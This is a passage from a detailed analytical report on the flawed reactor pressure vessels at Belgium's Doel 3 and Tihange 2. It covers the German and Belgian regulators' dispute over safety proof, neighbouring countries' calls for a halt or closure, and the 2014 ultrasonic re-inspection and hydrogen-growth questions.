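In Electrabel's two bending tests on VB395, both bars performed better than predicted, which FANC had taken as a sign that the method erred on the safe side. RSK's *Bewertung der Sicherheitsnachweise für die Reaktordruckbehälter der belgischen Kernkraftwerke Doel-3 / Tihange-2* (2018) explains why the commission disagreed.

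In each bar, only one crack carried much of the load, so the tests showed little about how neighbouring cracks affect one another. That crack was tilted by about 32 degrees, while the steepest tilt measured in VB395 was 15 degrees.

The prediction was also bound to be low. The toughness of brittle steel varies widely between samples, so engineers describe it with a statistical curve. Electrabel used the value that 99 samples in 100 would exceed. Almost any bar would therefore be stronger than predicted, whether or not the rest of the method was cautious.

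The Belgians answered that the calculation matched the tests only if they assumed a toughness above the median. With a median toughness, the method would have underestimated the strength of both bars. The RSK replied that two tests were too few to show that the method was cautious. If the method were exactly right, each bar would still have an even chance of being tougher than the median, and both would be tougher one time in four, so the tests are only weak evidence of caution.

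### The request and the refusal

Hendricks made her request public on 20 April. In BMUB's *Nuclear safety experts advocate further tests on Tihange 2 and Doel 3* (2016), she called for a temporary halt, "at least until further tests have been carried out". She said a halt would be a precaution and would show that Belgium took its neighbours' concerns seriously. Her deputy, Jochen Flasbarth, told reporters that Germany had never before made such a request to a neighbouring state, according to The Japan Times (2016).

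The RSK asked for more evidence in its conclusion but did not mention a shutdown. The minister decided that the reactors should be off in the meantime. Her ministry acknowledged in the same statement that Belgium's nuclear authorities, and ultimately Jambon, were responsible for safety.

Germany did not make clear when the halt should end. In its statement, the ministry asked for a halt until the open safety issues had been "clarified", which could have meant calculations and written answers. Hendricks spoke of further tests, which would take much longer.

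FANC said it was "surprised" by the request, according to NucNet's *German Minister Urges Belgium To Shut Down Reactors For ‘Further Investigation’* (2016). It had answered the German questions in writing in February, and it said the April meeting had not changed its view that both reactors met international standards. Its director general, Jan Bens, said FANC had already considered every issue the Germans raised. "Our conclusions remain unchanged, despite what Minister Hendricks says," NS Energy quoted him as saying. FANC offered further cooperation if the Germans were constructive.

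FANC also suspected a political motive. Its spokeswoman, Nele Scheerlinck, told the Belgian broadcaster BRF that Germany had decided to give up nuclear power and now seemed to want its neighbours to do the same, and that this debate had nothing to do with the technical questions. In parliament the finance minister, Johan Van Overtveldt, standing in for Jambon, saw no reason to take the reactors offline. He added that FANC, unlike its German counterpart, was independent of the government, BRF reported. The German request did come from a minister, but it was based on the doubts of independent experts who had accepted most of FANC's case.

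Dutch members of parliament asked their government whether the Netherlands should join the German request, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2016).

### Two standards of proof

FANC and the RSK had read much the same calculations but asked different questions about them. FANC had made Electrabel prove its case before the restart, but after approving it, FANC in effect expected critics to find something wrong with that proof. The RSK asked whether the evidence established that the safety margins would hold in an accident, as it would have done if nobody had yet approved anything. It found no sign that the margins would be breached, which answered FANC's question, but this was compatible with its conclusion that the margins had not been confirmed.

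There is a good argument for FANC's standard. No laboratory can test every arrangement of thousands of flakes, so any proof that a flawed vessel is safe must rely partly on calculation. Electrabel had chosen pessimistic inputs, and the calculated loads on the flakes were low enough to leave room for sizeable errors. Critics can always ask for another experiment, and if each request could stop a reactor, an operator would never know when it had proved enough.

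The RSK's own findings also weakened the case for a halt. It did not expect the vessels to fail in normal operation, so the danger was limited to rare accidents:

risk avoided by a halt = years off × yearly chance of a severe cooling accident × chance that the vessel then fails

Hendricks gave no figure for either chance. If both were small, two years without the reactors would have prevented very little expected harm.

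The German standard requires positive proof that the reactor vessel will not burst. This seems reasonable, because the safety systems cannot cope if it does. A lack of warning signs is reassuring only if someone has tested the conditions in which they would appear. By 2016 nobody had tested a cluster of flakes under loads from several directions, or under the sudden cooling that makes an accident dangerous.

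In 2013 FANC had accepted a flat allowance for extra brittleness as cautious, but the first irradiated samples of VB395 showed that it was not. The method for clusters of flakes was also meant to be cautious, but nobody had tested it under the conditions that mattered.

Belgium received the electricity, but an accident could also have harmed people in Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A regulator that considers only the benefits and harms in its own country will tend to demand too little proof of safety.

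The German standard makes more sense as a condition for restarting reactors than as a reason to shut down running ones. FANC had known about the limits of the engineering code since 2013 and could have asked for tests on clusters of flakes in 2014 and 2015, when the reactors were already shut down. By April 2016, the same tests would have required another shutdown.

### What a halt would have cost

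Each reactor had a capacity of about one gigawatt, Reuters reported in *Germany asks Belgium to take two nuclear reactors offline* (2016). Together they made up about 14 percent of Belgium's installed capacity, according to Law in Action's *Nuclear Power Crossing Borders*. They probably produced a larger share of its electricity, because nuclear plants usually run for more hours than others. The two had about a third of the 5.9-gigawatt capacity of Belgium's seven reactors, so if all seven ran for similar hours, the two supplied nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

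Belgium had just gone 21 months without Doel 3 and Tihange 2, so a halt was feasible, but it would have left the country more dependent on its other five reactors. The German broadcaster DW reported that Belgium's seven reactors had gone offline around ten times in two years because of technical problems and minor emergencies. FANC's stated reasons for refusing a halt were about safety, not electricity supply.

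If Belgium had waited for every result, a temporary halt could have come close to permanent closure. The experiments that the RSK wanted were still under way in May 2018, 25 months after Germany's request. A halt until then would have used up nearly a third of the time that the reactors had left under Belgian law.

Germany might have avoided this with a narrower request, for a halt only until Electrabel had done the missing calculations. It could also have asked for a deadline for the experiments and a new shutdown if a test went badly. FANC had done something similar with its own deferred tests in 2013.

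### The answers of 2018

After the refusal, the experts kept exchanging letters. FANC asked the ministry for details of the open points in May 2016 and answered them in September. The RSK discussed the answers into 2017, then sent FANC a paper on the four points it still thought essential. German and Belgian experts met in Brussels on 2 February 2018, and the RSK adopted a full assessment on 23 May.

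The Belgians presented new calculations in Brussels that settled most of the matter. The RSK had worried that large flakes might hide smaller ones behind them. Electrabel's side modelled the worst case, two equally large parallel cracks close to the inner surface, and found that the hidden one raised the load on the crack by just under 5 percent, after which the RSK considered the point closed.

The new calculation assumed a tension of 100 megapascals throughout the first 25 mm of steel beneath the cladding. This was half the highest value measured in Stuttgart, but by then the RSK was asking only for a moderate tension, and the calculation extended it well beyond the few millimetres where the Belgians expected it. The two worst flakes within those 25 mm still passed by a wide margin.

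The RSK also dropped its objection about streaks of cold water, because both Belgian plants follow a standard design by the American manufacturer Westinghouse, for which earlier international research had justified assuming even cooling. To check the collapse load, the Belgians modelled a representative cluster of flakes in three dimensions at 1.5 times the design pressure. In the model, the steel between the flakes stretched only to a limited extent, and no zones of permanent deformation linked one flake to another. The RSK accepted that the vessels met the American code on this point.

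These answers partly support FANC's confidence, since none of the new calculations revealed a serious error. They also undermine Bens's claim that the Germans had raised nothing new. FANC may already have considered the tension beneath the cladding and the behaviour of cracks near collapse, but Electrabel's side still had to produce calculations on both after the restart.

Part of the remaining doubt about clusters concerned the formula that Tractebel, Electrabel's sister company, used to combine the forces that pull a crack open with those that slide its faces past each other. The formula treats steel as equally resistant to both, but a German engineering guideline sets its resistance to sliding at 0.87 times its resistance to pulling, so sliding forces should count for about 15 percent more. The worst flaw in Tihange 2, a single crack very near the inner surface, had 0.52 times the acceptable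 diameter, which corresponds to roughly 72 percent of the permitted load. Even if all of that load were sliding, the correction would raise it to only about 83 percent of the permitted load.

The formula matters little for a crack on its own. The RSK was more concerned about cracks close enough to change the load on one another, and it wrote that the calculations for such clusters went beyond scientifically established methods.

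Two research programmes were meant to fill this gap. Bel V was working with France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, and its atomic energy commission, CEA, on bending tests of cross-shaped samples cut from VB395. These samples stretch in two directions at once, unlike the earlier bars. In Germany, several university institutes were studying clusters of cracks with funding from the economics ministry, and FANC confirmed that Belgian institutions would take part.

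In 2016 the RSK wrote that more evidence was needed to confirm the margins. In 2018, without waiting for the results of either programme, it wrote that the research could help further support the methods, and it no longer made its judgement of the vessels depend on the outcome. But it did not say that the vessels would keep the required margin against cracking in an accident, so it never fully withdrew the second half of its 2016 finding.

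### Experts and ministers

The experts had moved a long way towards FANC's position, and the ministry moved less. In *Exchange with Belgium helps resolve outstanding issues on Doel und Tihange* (2018), the ministry, by then renamed BMU, announced that most of the questions were resolved. On one point it went slightly further than its advisers. The RSK had written that the question about testing the methods remained, but the ministry described it as "answered", with more experiments as a way to make the results more robust.

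Hendricks's successor, Svenja Schulze, said the 2016 request had been right because several safety issues were unresolved at the time, and regretted that Belgium had not complied. She did not repeat the request, but said the new assessment had not changed her critical attitude to old nuclear plants in neighbouring countries. She added that she was happy whenever one closed early and would hold Belgium to its promise not to extend the lives of Doel and Tihange.

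Scheerlinck had suspected in 2016 that the request was part of Germany's phase-out policy. Schulze's statement shows that the ministry wanted its neighbours to give up nuclear power, but not that the technical doubts were a pretext. The RSK dropped most of them once it had seen the missing calculations, and the ministry published that result even though it weakened the case for a shutdown.

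## The case for permanent closure made by border governments and critical experts

Germany asked Belgium to stop the two reactors until further tests were done. Other critics wanted them closed permanently because they thought only cutting up the vessels would show for certain what the flaws were and how the steel around them had aged. Every other test had to use steel from elsewhere, so they expected a halt for more research to leave the same doubts.

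Ilse Tweer, a materials scientist, made the fullest case for permanent closure. Rebecca Harms, co-president of the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, commissioned three studies from her between 2012 and 2016. When the group presented the last one, Harms said that running the reactors was irresponsible and that FANC treated awkward test results as exceptions (Greens/EFA, *Belgian nuclear reactors*, 2016). Tweer and Wolfgang Renneberg set out the argument again in *Material Problems in Reactor Pressure Vessels* (2018).

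### A vessel that nobody would have bought

Nuclear engineers rely on several layers of defence, starting with high quality in design, materials and construction, then regular inspection, and only then emergency systems, which are no help if the reactor vessel bursts. Tweer and Renneberg argued that steel with thousands of flaws does not meet the quality requirement, and that the vessels were therefore "not licensable" in 2018 and had not been when they were new.

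FANC had conceded much of this. In January 2013 it wrote that the manufacturer and the operator would probably have refused a vessel part with thousands of reported flaws, whether in the 1970s or today, and that Electrabel had to show "with certainty" that the vessels would hold in all circumstances. Critics could fairly say that FANC's approval of the second restart fell short of certainty, since it called hydrogen flakes the "most likely" origin of the flaws and significant growth "unlikely".

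The claim "not licensable" goes further than the evidence, though. AIB-Vinçotte thought that the flaws might have met the acceptance limits of the 1970s, and experts from foreign regulators left open whether the shells should have passed. FANC's remark was about what the manufacturer and the operator would have done, not what the code required, and a buyer can refuse a part that the code allows.

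Another, more basic objection is that quality at manufacture matters because it helps predict whether a vessel will break, and engineers can calculate that more directly once inspectors have measured the flaws. Tweer replied that the calculation still needs the toughness of the flaked steel, which nobody could measure in the vessels themselves. On Electrabel's figures, nearly all the flakes would pass however brittle the steel became, provided the flakes did not grow. If they had grown since the 1970s, they could grow again, so the old inspection records became important evidence.

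### What the inspectors of the 1970s recorded

RDM, the Rotterdam yard that forged the rings, knew about hydrogen flakes. It had planned to make both vessels' transition rings, which sit below the core shells, from a single ingot. Its inspectors accepted the Doel 3 ring with minor flaws but rejected the Tihange 2 ring because of hydrogen flakes, and the yard made a new one. RDM's rules also required inspectors to report smaller signals than the American code did. After reviewing these rules, the experts from foreign regulators concluded that the inspectors could have detected the flaws found in 2012 and should have reported them.

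FANC noted some evidence that a surviving early report of a large zone of flaws in the Doel 3 upper core shell is in the wrong file and really describes the lower core shell, which has by far the most flaws. If so, someone at the yard saw the flaws before the ring went into the vessel, and the yard still certified the ring as free of them.

This would help both sides. It would support Electrabel's account that the flaws date from manufacture, the less dangerous explanation, but it would also mean that a false certificate had allowed the ring into a reactor. The yard would share the blame, because Electrabel wrote in 2012 that the customer and the regulator of the time had witnessed all the required inspections.

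Nobody has established why the final reports omit the flaws. The Belgian scientists who advised FANC thought human factors might be the reason, but FANC replied that no one could prove this. The results of the manual ultrasonic inspections are missing. FANC concluded that the manufacturing files alone could not confirm that the flaws had been there from the start. It saw nothing more to learn from the files, so it asked Electrabel for nothing more on the subject. In May 2017 the German government told its parliament that FANC could not reconstruct from the records why the inspectors had missed the flaws.

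Tweer and Renneberg wrote, correctly, that fraud could not be excluded, but they offered no evidence of it. Their stronger point was that every explanation for the flaws counts against the vessels. If the flaws were there in the 1970s, the inspection system had failed, and if they were not, they had formed while the reactors were running. The first possibility is embarrassing for the manufacturer and the authorities, but only the second would undermine the calculations used to justify the restart.

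### Tweer's technical objections

Tweer doubted that the flaws were hydrogen flakes. Bel V itself had written that single flakes larger than about 25 to 30 mm were practically impossible, yet the 2014 scan of Doel 3 recorded a flaw 179 mm long. She concluded that the flaws had either grown or were not hydrogen flakes. StädteRegion Aachen's *Nichtigkeitsklage* (2016), its lawsuit against the restart, reports FANC's answer that new measuring rules required inspectors to count flakes lying close together as one long flake. This explains how a length of 179 mm is possible, but it does not prove that no flaws grew.

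She also asked why only the core shells had flakes. Electrabel's ranking of the rings by ingot size, sulphur and hydrogen partly explains this. She also overstated the pattern, because the 2012 scan found 71 flaws in the Doel 3 transition ring, although they were not clustered like those in the core shells.

In her 2016 Greens/EFA study, *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS*, Tweer argued that VB395 could not stand in for the vessels because it had a different manufacturing and heat-treatment history. She also called Electrabel and FANC inconsistent for relying on VB395 to show that flakes did not weaken the steel, then calling it an outlier when it became unexpectedly brittle under radiation. FANC replied that Electrabel had included the extra brittleness in its formulas anyway, as a precaution. FANC therefore did not simply discard the bad result, contrary to what Harms's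 criticism implied. Tweer and Renneberg still objected that, at the radiation doses the largest flaws would receive, the 2015 formulas allowed for less embrittlement than the 2012 formula with its extra 50°C.

Their most specific claim concerned the American limit of 132°C on the reference temperature. Using Electrabel's new formulas, they calculated end-of-life values of 118 to 123°C for the four core shells, a few degrees higher than Electrabel's own figures but still below the limit. They then argued that the starting value for the Tihange 2 upper core shell, −25.4°C, did not fit the test data, and objected that Electrabel had removed the allowance for scatter in that value. If the true starting value were about 9°C higher, the shell would reach the limit. They wrote in one passage that it was doubtful whether the vessel met the limit and in another that it did not, but their evidence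 supports only the first statement.

FANC's *International Expert Review Board* (2015), the final report of the board that assessed the embrittlement formulas, also lists in its contents a minority concern about the margins in the steel's initial toughness. Tweer and Renneberg cited a board member who thought that the pattern of flaws near the cladding of one shell cast doubt on the hydrogen-flake explanation.

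Another objection was that Oak Ridge's calculations counted on an effect by which steel that has carried a heavy load while warm can withstand more when it later cools. American rules allow this but French rules do not, and Tweer and Renneberg inferred from a Belgian diagram that Belgian practice did not either. They added that the evidence for the effect came from test pieces, not whole vessels. If they were right about the rules, Oak Ridge's screening was more lenient than a Belgian one would have been, and so is weaker support for Electrabel's result.

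They also asked why Electrabel had warmed the emergency cooling water at Doel 3 from 7°C in 2012 to 40°C in 2014 but had not done so at Tihange 2. They found no published explanation.

The paper's objections about uneven cooling, tension beneath the cladding and the collapse load relied on the German doubts of April 2016, which the RSK dropped in May 2018, a month after the paper's date. The RSK never adopted Tweer's view that the vessels could not be licensed.

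### A risk that the neighbours had not accepted

The border authorities argued differently, relying on their residents' proximity to the plant as well as on the condition of the steel. About 540,000 people live in the Aachen city region, roughly 60 km from Tihange. In 2014 Germany's radiation protection commission recommended planning for accidents up to 100 km from a nuclear plant. In January 2016 FANC's own Scientific Council cited advice from European regulators that people up to 100 km away might need to shelter indoors and take iodine tablets.

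State law requires StädteRegion Aachen to prepare for disasters on its territory. That same month its officials discussed how to distribute iodine tablets to local municipalities. The region therefore had to prepare for an accident at a plant it could not inspect and whose regulator did not answer to its voters.

Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés, considered a motion in which all parties warned that a serious accident nearby could threaten the country's existence. They called both the restart and the Belgian ministers' answers about the vessels unsatisfactory or unacceptable, and urged the immediate closure of the two reactors.

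The difficulty with this argument is that it applies to any reactor near a border, however good its steel. Luxembourg's parties accepted this and, in the same motion, asked their government to work for the closure of three French plants. The flaws made their case more urgent, but it did not depend on them. Belgium could reply that its neighbours were objecting to nuclear power itself. Even so, people who had lived with the ordinary risk of a reactor for thirty years could reasonably refuse the extra risk of a vessel that its buyer would probably have rejected.

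### The public campaign

DW's *German city of Aachen to sue Belgian power plant* (2016) reported that more than 1,500 people demonstrated in Aachen in December 2015. In 2017 citizens' groups from Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and Luxembourg organised a 90 km human chain from Tihange to Aachen, according to the Dutch anti-nuclear group WISE Nederland (2023). The chain passed through Maastricht, and DW put the number of participants in the tens of thousands.

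A year later the groups gave FANC a petition with half a million signatures. FANC's spokesman, Sylvain Jonckheere, said the agency had listened to their fears but still considered both reactors safe, according to The Brussels Times' *The safety of Tihange 2 and Doel 3 is guaranteed, FANC maintains*.

### Who asked for what

Campaigners, several parliaments and local authorities wanted closure, but the national governments asked for less. The clearest evidence is ANVS's *Resolution endorsed by Dutch Parliament* (2017), a set of letters that the Dutch nuclear authority exchanged with Germany and Luxembourg in June and July 2017.

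| Body | More information | Temporary halt | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| German government | Questions to FANC, from January 2016 | Requested in April 2016 | Deliberately not demanded |
| Luxembourg government | Talks with Belgium and FANC, January and April 2016 | Backed the German request on 22 April 2016 | Not in 2016; by 2025 it wanted at-risk plants closed, including Tihange and Doel |
| Luxembourg parliament | Wanted a fuller exchange with Belgium | – | All-party motion after 18 January 2016, for both reactors |
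| Dutch government | Regular talks with Belgium | No request by June 2017 | Saw no reason to ask, June 2017 |
| Dutch House of Representatives | – | – | June 2016, for both reactors; 2017, for the Tihange plant |
| Aachen city region | – | – | Lawsuit of February 2016 over Tihange 2 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate | Took part in the expert talks of April 2016 | – | Took Aachen's side in litigation over Tihange 2 |
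| Maastricht and Wiltz | – | – | Took Aachen's side in litigation over Tihange 2 |

The last two rows rest on weaker evidence than the others. Plaintiffs ask for what a court can grant, so a lawsuit is a less reliable guide to a government's position than a letter to Belgium. The Aachen region, for example, announced that it aimed to decommission Tihange 2, but its suit in the Belgian Council of State asked the judges to annul FANC's permission for the restart. An annulment would not necessarily have prevented FANC from granting permission again.

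Agence Europe's *Dutch Parliament wants to close two Belgian nuclear reactors* (2016) reported that in June 2016 Dutch members of parliament asked their government to press Belgium to close both reactors. In 2017 they told it to "join" Germany and Luxembourg in calling for the closure of Tihange, but they had misunderstood, as neither government had asked for that. The Dutch authority wrote to both governments to find out what they had requested.

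The German ministry replied that it had "deliberately" not demanded a shutdown. It saw no legal basis for one and preferred cooperation with Belgium. It suggested that ministers from the three countries could send Belgium a joint letter.

Luxembourg was more candid about the evidence in its answer. Its experts had attended FANC's workshop in January 2016 and had not found weaknesses serious enough to challenge the Belgian position. Because the country had little nuclear expertise, it decided to wait for the German analysis. The cabinet then backed the German request without asking its experts to assess that analysis, and took no further concrete steps.

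Luxembourg's position later hardened. In talks with Belgian ministers in 2025, it repeated its request to close at-risk plants, naming Tihange and Doel, and opposed extending the life of Tihange 3 or building new reactors near its border (Luxembourg government, 2025). Doel 3 and Tihange 2 had already shut.

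## Whether the flaws were measured correctly and could grow

The large safety margins Electrabel calculated were valid only if its list of flaws was right. The list would be wrong if the ultrasonic scan had missed or undersized flakes, or if the flakes were growing. In February 2014 Electrabel learned that its 2012 scan had undersized many of them. Nobody found evidence of growth, but two professors argued that hydrogen from the cooling water could make the flakes grow.

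### How a scan finds and sizes a flaw

An ultrasonic probe sends sound pulses into the steel. A gap in the metal reflects part of the sound, and the delay before the echo returns gives its depth. The flakes lie almost parallel to the vessel wall, so probes that aim straight into the wall get the strongest echoes from them. A tilted flake reflects some of the sound away from the probe, and the small facets on its surface weaken the echo further.

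Sound steel also returns faint echoes, so inspectors set a threshold and report only stronger signals. They measure echoes in decibels against the echo from a drilled hole 2 mm wide, and every drop of 6 decibels halves the strength. With a threshold of −18 decibels, inspectors report echoes at least one-eighth as strong as the reference, and with −24 decibels they report those at least one-sixteenth as strong. Lowering the threshold raises the number of echoes reported even if the steel has not changed.

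Inspectors size a flaw by moving the probe along the surface and watching the echo rise and fall. They usually find the point where the echo is strongest, then the points on either side where it has dropped to half that strength, and report the distance between those two outer points. A flaw smaller than the sound beam tends to look about as wide as the beam, which at its narrowest was 3 mm for the shallowest steel and 12 mm for the deepest.

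### The surprise of February 2014

Intercontrôle, part of Areva, ran the trials that FANC had let Electrabel defer in 2013, using a block of the forging VB395. FANC had earlier objected that VB395 lacked the cladding and heat treatment of a reactor vessel, so the block first received both. According to Electrabel, the engineers then cut it into three pieces. They left the cladding on one, machined the surface of another at an angle of 15 degrees so that its flakes appeared tilted to the probe, and removed steel from the third to bring its flakes closer to the surface. After scanning the pieces, they cut out about 100 flakes, sliced them into 1 mm sections and reconstructed their true shapes.

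Many flakes were larger than the 2012 method had reported. A single flake can return several peaks of different strength because it has facets. The 2012 software measured around the strongest peak and could discard weaker parts of the same flake as noise. The corrected method also applies the half-strength rule to the smaller peaks nearby.

SCP's *Report on Independent Analysis and Advice Regarding the Safety Case 2015* (2015), written by Electrabel's internal safety reviewers, gives average flaw sizes for the clad piece of 15.3 by 11.6 mm with the old method and 32.8 by 25.1 mm with the corrected one. The reviewers call this a change of about 53 percent because they divided by the new size, but the average more than doubled relative to the old size. Part of the increase is deliberate overestimation, because the corrected method often reports close neighbours as one large flaw. Electrabel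 found that the corrected method measured the vast majority of flaws as larger than the real flakes.

The trials also showed that the 2012 settings could not detect flakes tilted by up to 16 degrees with the required confidence. Electrabel lowered the thresholds and used a more sensitive probe for the steel nearest the cladding. Since 100 flakes could not cover every combination of depth, size and tilt, the engineers used software to simulate the rest. The software could only model flat, smooth flaws, so the engineers compared its results with echoes from real flakes and adjusted the settings to account for the difference.

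SCP reports that the engineers changed the threshold several times to fit the results from the cut flakes. They therefore tuned the method partly on the same flakes they used to check it. A trial on flakes from another forging would have been stronger evidence. Even so, a method tested on about 100 real flakes was much better than the one FANC had accepted in 2013.

### About 60 percent more flaws

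Electrabel scanned both vessels again in 2014 and applied the corrected method. The results for Doel 3 were:

| Doel 3 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the lower core shell | 7,205 | 11,607 |
| Flaws in the upper core shell | 857 | 1,440 |
| Average size, lower core shell | 9.6 × 7.6 mm | 16.0 × 12.7 mm |
| Average size, upper core shell | 8.8 × 7.6 mm | 13.7 × 12.3 mm |
| Largest dimensions, lower core shell | 67.9 × 38.4 mm | 179.0 × 72.3 mm |
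| Largest dimensions, upper core shell | 31.0 × 26.4 mm | 56.4 × 45.3 mm |

The flaw count for Doel 3 rose 62 percent, from 8,062 to 13,047. For Tihange 2, Bel V gives a rise of about 60 percent from the 2012 total of 2,011. Oak Ridge gives a total of 16,196 flaws for the two vessels combined, which would leave 3,149 for Tihange 2, a rise of 57 percent. The average flaw size across the two vessels grew by a factor of about 1.5.

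The higher count came from the lower thresholds, the new probe and a different division of the wall's depth between the probes, not from the corrected sizing. When Electrabel, at SCP's request, applied the corrected sizing to the 2012 recordings without lowering the thresholds, the Doel 3 count fell to 7,765 because some neighbouring flaws merged. The 2014 total is 68 percent above that figure, which may explain why Bel V put the rise at Doel 3 at "close to 70%".

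The newly reported flaws lay in the same parts of the wall as the old ones, so the flaws were closer together. In the affected parts of the Doel 3 lower core shell, the average density rose from 5.0 to 6.4 flaws per litre of steel, and the highest from 25.8 to 32.4.

Bel V had not expected so many new flaws just beneath the cladding, where sudden cooling puts the steel under the most tension. The flaw count roughly doubled in the first 10 mm of the Doel 3 lower core shell. In the trials, lowering the old probe's threshold to the new level had raised the count on the test block only from nine to ten. Bel V asked Electrabel to explain the difference.

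Electrabel examined two typical sectors of this layer and found 104 newly reported flaws whose echoes exceeded even the 2012 threshold, so the new probe must have picked up flaws that the old one had missed. On average the new flaws in the layer were about half the size of those already known. None was longer than 24 mm, and they formed no clusters. Bel V accepted that the probe explained a significant part of the increase. But the trials on the block had not predicted how the method would perform on the vessel, which is a reason for caution about other results based on VB395.

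Bel V also asked whether an even lower threshold would reveal many more flaws in the shallow steel. Electrabel said it would add only a small percentage, and that some of these would probably be false signals. A separate probe angled at 15 degrees found no steeply tilted flakes.

The reviewers were less sure about the height of each flake, its extent through the thickness of the wall. Height determines how far the flake tilts in the strength calculation. Electrabel kept its 2012 method of measuring height because the cut flakes had shown that it erred on the safe side. SCP noted that the method might underestimate the height of flakes with several peaks. AIB-Vinçotte asked for a comparison with an alternative method, and this comparison covered 1,527 flaws in the Doel 3 lower core shell. The two methods gave equivalent heights for flaws up to 20 mm across, measured along the wall, but the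 alternative gave greater heights for the largest flaws. SCP let Electrabel keep the 2012 method because the alternative heights did not change the outcome of the strength calculation.

### Flaws at the edge of the cladding

Some echoes came from the boundary between the vessel steel and its cladding. Electrabel classified them as imperfections that were left by the cladding process and do not extend into the steel. In May 2013, after a new review of the Tihange 2 data, FANC agreed that the few in that vessel should not count as hydrogen flakes.

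By 2015 Electrabel was no longer completely certain whether some of these flaws were flakes. Doel 3 had 301 of them, in addition to the 13,047 flaws in its total. Of the 301, 268 were in the lower core shell, mostly where the flakes reach up to the cladding. After what FANC calls "extensive discussions" with the Belgian authorities, Electrabel treated them all as flakes in the strength calculation and promised to check them for growth in later scans.

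Bel V still thought these flaws were not cracks and posed no danger, and SCP reported that including them did not affect the result. The change made the safety case more cautious, but also shows that the 2013 classification had been too confident.

### What the new measurements did to the margins

Bel V asked Electrabel to repeat the 2012 calculation with the new measurements, treating each flaw as a separate circular crack. At Doel 3, two flaws exceeded the acceptable size, where none had before. Another 17 were between 50% and 100% of the acceptable size, up from four. Bel V concluded that the flaws had a "substantially increased structural significance".

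Every flaw nevertheless passed Electrabel's final calculation in 2015, partly because the calculation used more detailed models and new rules for grouping nearby flakes. Bel V wrote that some groups would probably have exceeded the limit under the 2012 rules. It accepted the new rules only after reconsidering its screening test, which had assumed the stricter ones. Electrabel had a sound reason for the change, because three-dimensional calculations describe the flakes better than the two-dimensional ones behind the old rules. But the change loosened the rules just as the measurements got worse, so the margins of 2013 and 2015 are not directly comparable.

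### Whether the flakes had grown

Growing flakes would also have produced more and larger echoes in 2014 than in 2012. To separate growth from the change of method, Electrabel reanalysed the original recordings of both scans with the 2012 thresholds and the corrected sizing. It then compared the size and echo strength of each flaw, using criteria from the French code for inspecting reactors in service, and found no new flaws and no growth. AIB-Vinçotte noted that where a flaw appeared in only one scan, the inspectors found a matching echo below the threshold in the other. The remaining differences were within the tolerances set beforehand.

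Bel V asked Electrabel to explain the largest flaws, including the 179 mm one that Tweer cited as a possible sign of growth. Electrabel first showed that the largest flaws already seen in 2012 were groups of smaller flakes that appeared as single flaws at the lower threshold. Bel V then asked about large flaws with weak echoes. The longest flaw that the 2012 scan had not reported measured 55 mm, and the largest of these flaws also had several separate peaks, as a cluster would.

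Bel V also proposed checking the echoes from the flakes' edges for signs of growth. Hydrogen flakes have faceted surfaces, but any part that had grown in service should be flat and give a strong, even echo around the flake's edge. Electrabel reported no such echoes in either vessel. Bel V considered this further evidence against growth by any mechanism, although that conclusion assumes that flakes grow like other fatigue cracks, which spread under repeated loading.

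The comparison between scans was weaker evidence, because the reactors had run for less than a year between them. Bel V wrote that the results were positive but were not experimental evidence that the flakes were stable. Electrabel called this period "one complete cycle", while Bel V called it less than a full cycle.

A rough calculation supports Bel V's caution. A flake that doubled to 15 mm at a steady rate over the reactor's first thirty years would have grown by about a quarter of a millimetre a year, probably too little for the two scans to show. The search for flat edges is more useful because it covers growth over the reactor's whole life.

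FANC considered fatigue the only mechanism that could, in theory, make the flakes grow, and expected its effect to be limited. Electrabel had calculated that it would be insignificant over forty years. To check this, FANC required new scans with the corrected method at the end of the next operating cycle and at least every three years after that. Electrabel had already used this method in 2014, so inspectors could compare later results directly with that scan.

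### Hydrogen from the cooling water

Walter Bogaerts and Digby Macdonald challenged the view that only fatigue could make the flakes grow. FANC's *Doel 3 & Tihange 2 RPV issue* (2015), a note for its Scientific Council, sets out their hypothesis. Corrosion releases hydrogen atoms on the water side of the vessel, radiation produces more by splitting water molecules, and nuclear reactions can also create some. The atoms are small enough to move through steel. When they reach a flake, they can pair up into hydrogen gas, which may collect there and build up pressure. The oil and chemical industries call this kind of damage hydrogen blistering.

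The hypothesis challenged a central argument for restart, that the direction of the flakes kept the load on them low. Gas inside a flake would push its faces apart whatever their direction. The professors added that hydrogen could make the steel around the flakes more brittle.

Electrabel had already rejected the idea of such growth in 2012. It estimated that the steel would take up well under 0.1 parts per million of hydrogen in service, whereas flakes form above about 0.8 parts per million. It also pointed out that hydrogen would enter from the inner surface, so the largest flakes should be there, but they were 40 to 60 mm deep. Finally, it argued that older Russian-type reactors, which have no steel cladding to slow the hydrogen down, had not suffered such cracking. This is less convincing, because the absence of cracking in vessels with no known flakes is weak evidence about what happens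 when gas collects in flakes.

### The professors' group

The four Belgian professors FANC had asked to examine the hypothesis held hearings on 14 April and 29 May 2015. Bogaerts attended both and Macdonald only the first. The three outside specialists, Peter Scott, Liane Smith and Joris Proost, attended the second.

In its September 2015 report, the group ruled out growth through hydrogen pressure at the operating temperature of about 300°C, because the steel is tough at that temperature and the gas pressure in a flake would be about one bar or less. The group was more concerned about cooling, when the pressure could rise while the steel became less tough. It also thought no experiment could settle the question, because nobody could reproduce the operating conditions in a laboratory. A model by the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK•CEN was useful, but the group wrote that Electrabel had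 not made full use of it.

The group therefore recommended that Electrabel show that its estimates of gas pressure during cooling were cautious, and that it recalculate the load on the worst flakes in an emergency cooldown, adding the gas pressure to the stress from the cold water. The group also called for regular scans. FANC lists these as a third recommendation, but its final evaluation leaves them out of its list. FANC still made such scans a condition of the restart.

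Electrabel answered in October. For a normal cooldown over 24 hours, it found that even an assumed pressure of 100 bar inside the flakes made little difference to the worst of them. It expected the real pressure to be about one bar or lower. For a small leak in the cooling circuit, it calculated that the stress from cooling would peak after about 17 minutes, but the gas pressure would peak only after several days.

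### Why FANC ruled the mechanism out

FANC's main reason was that the pressure in a flake cannot keep rising. Hydrogen gas in a flake can split back into atoms and leave through the steel. Over time the flake reaches a balance with the hydrogen dissolved in the cooling water, after which as much hydrogen leaves as enters. Running the reactor longer would not raise the pressure beyond that point.

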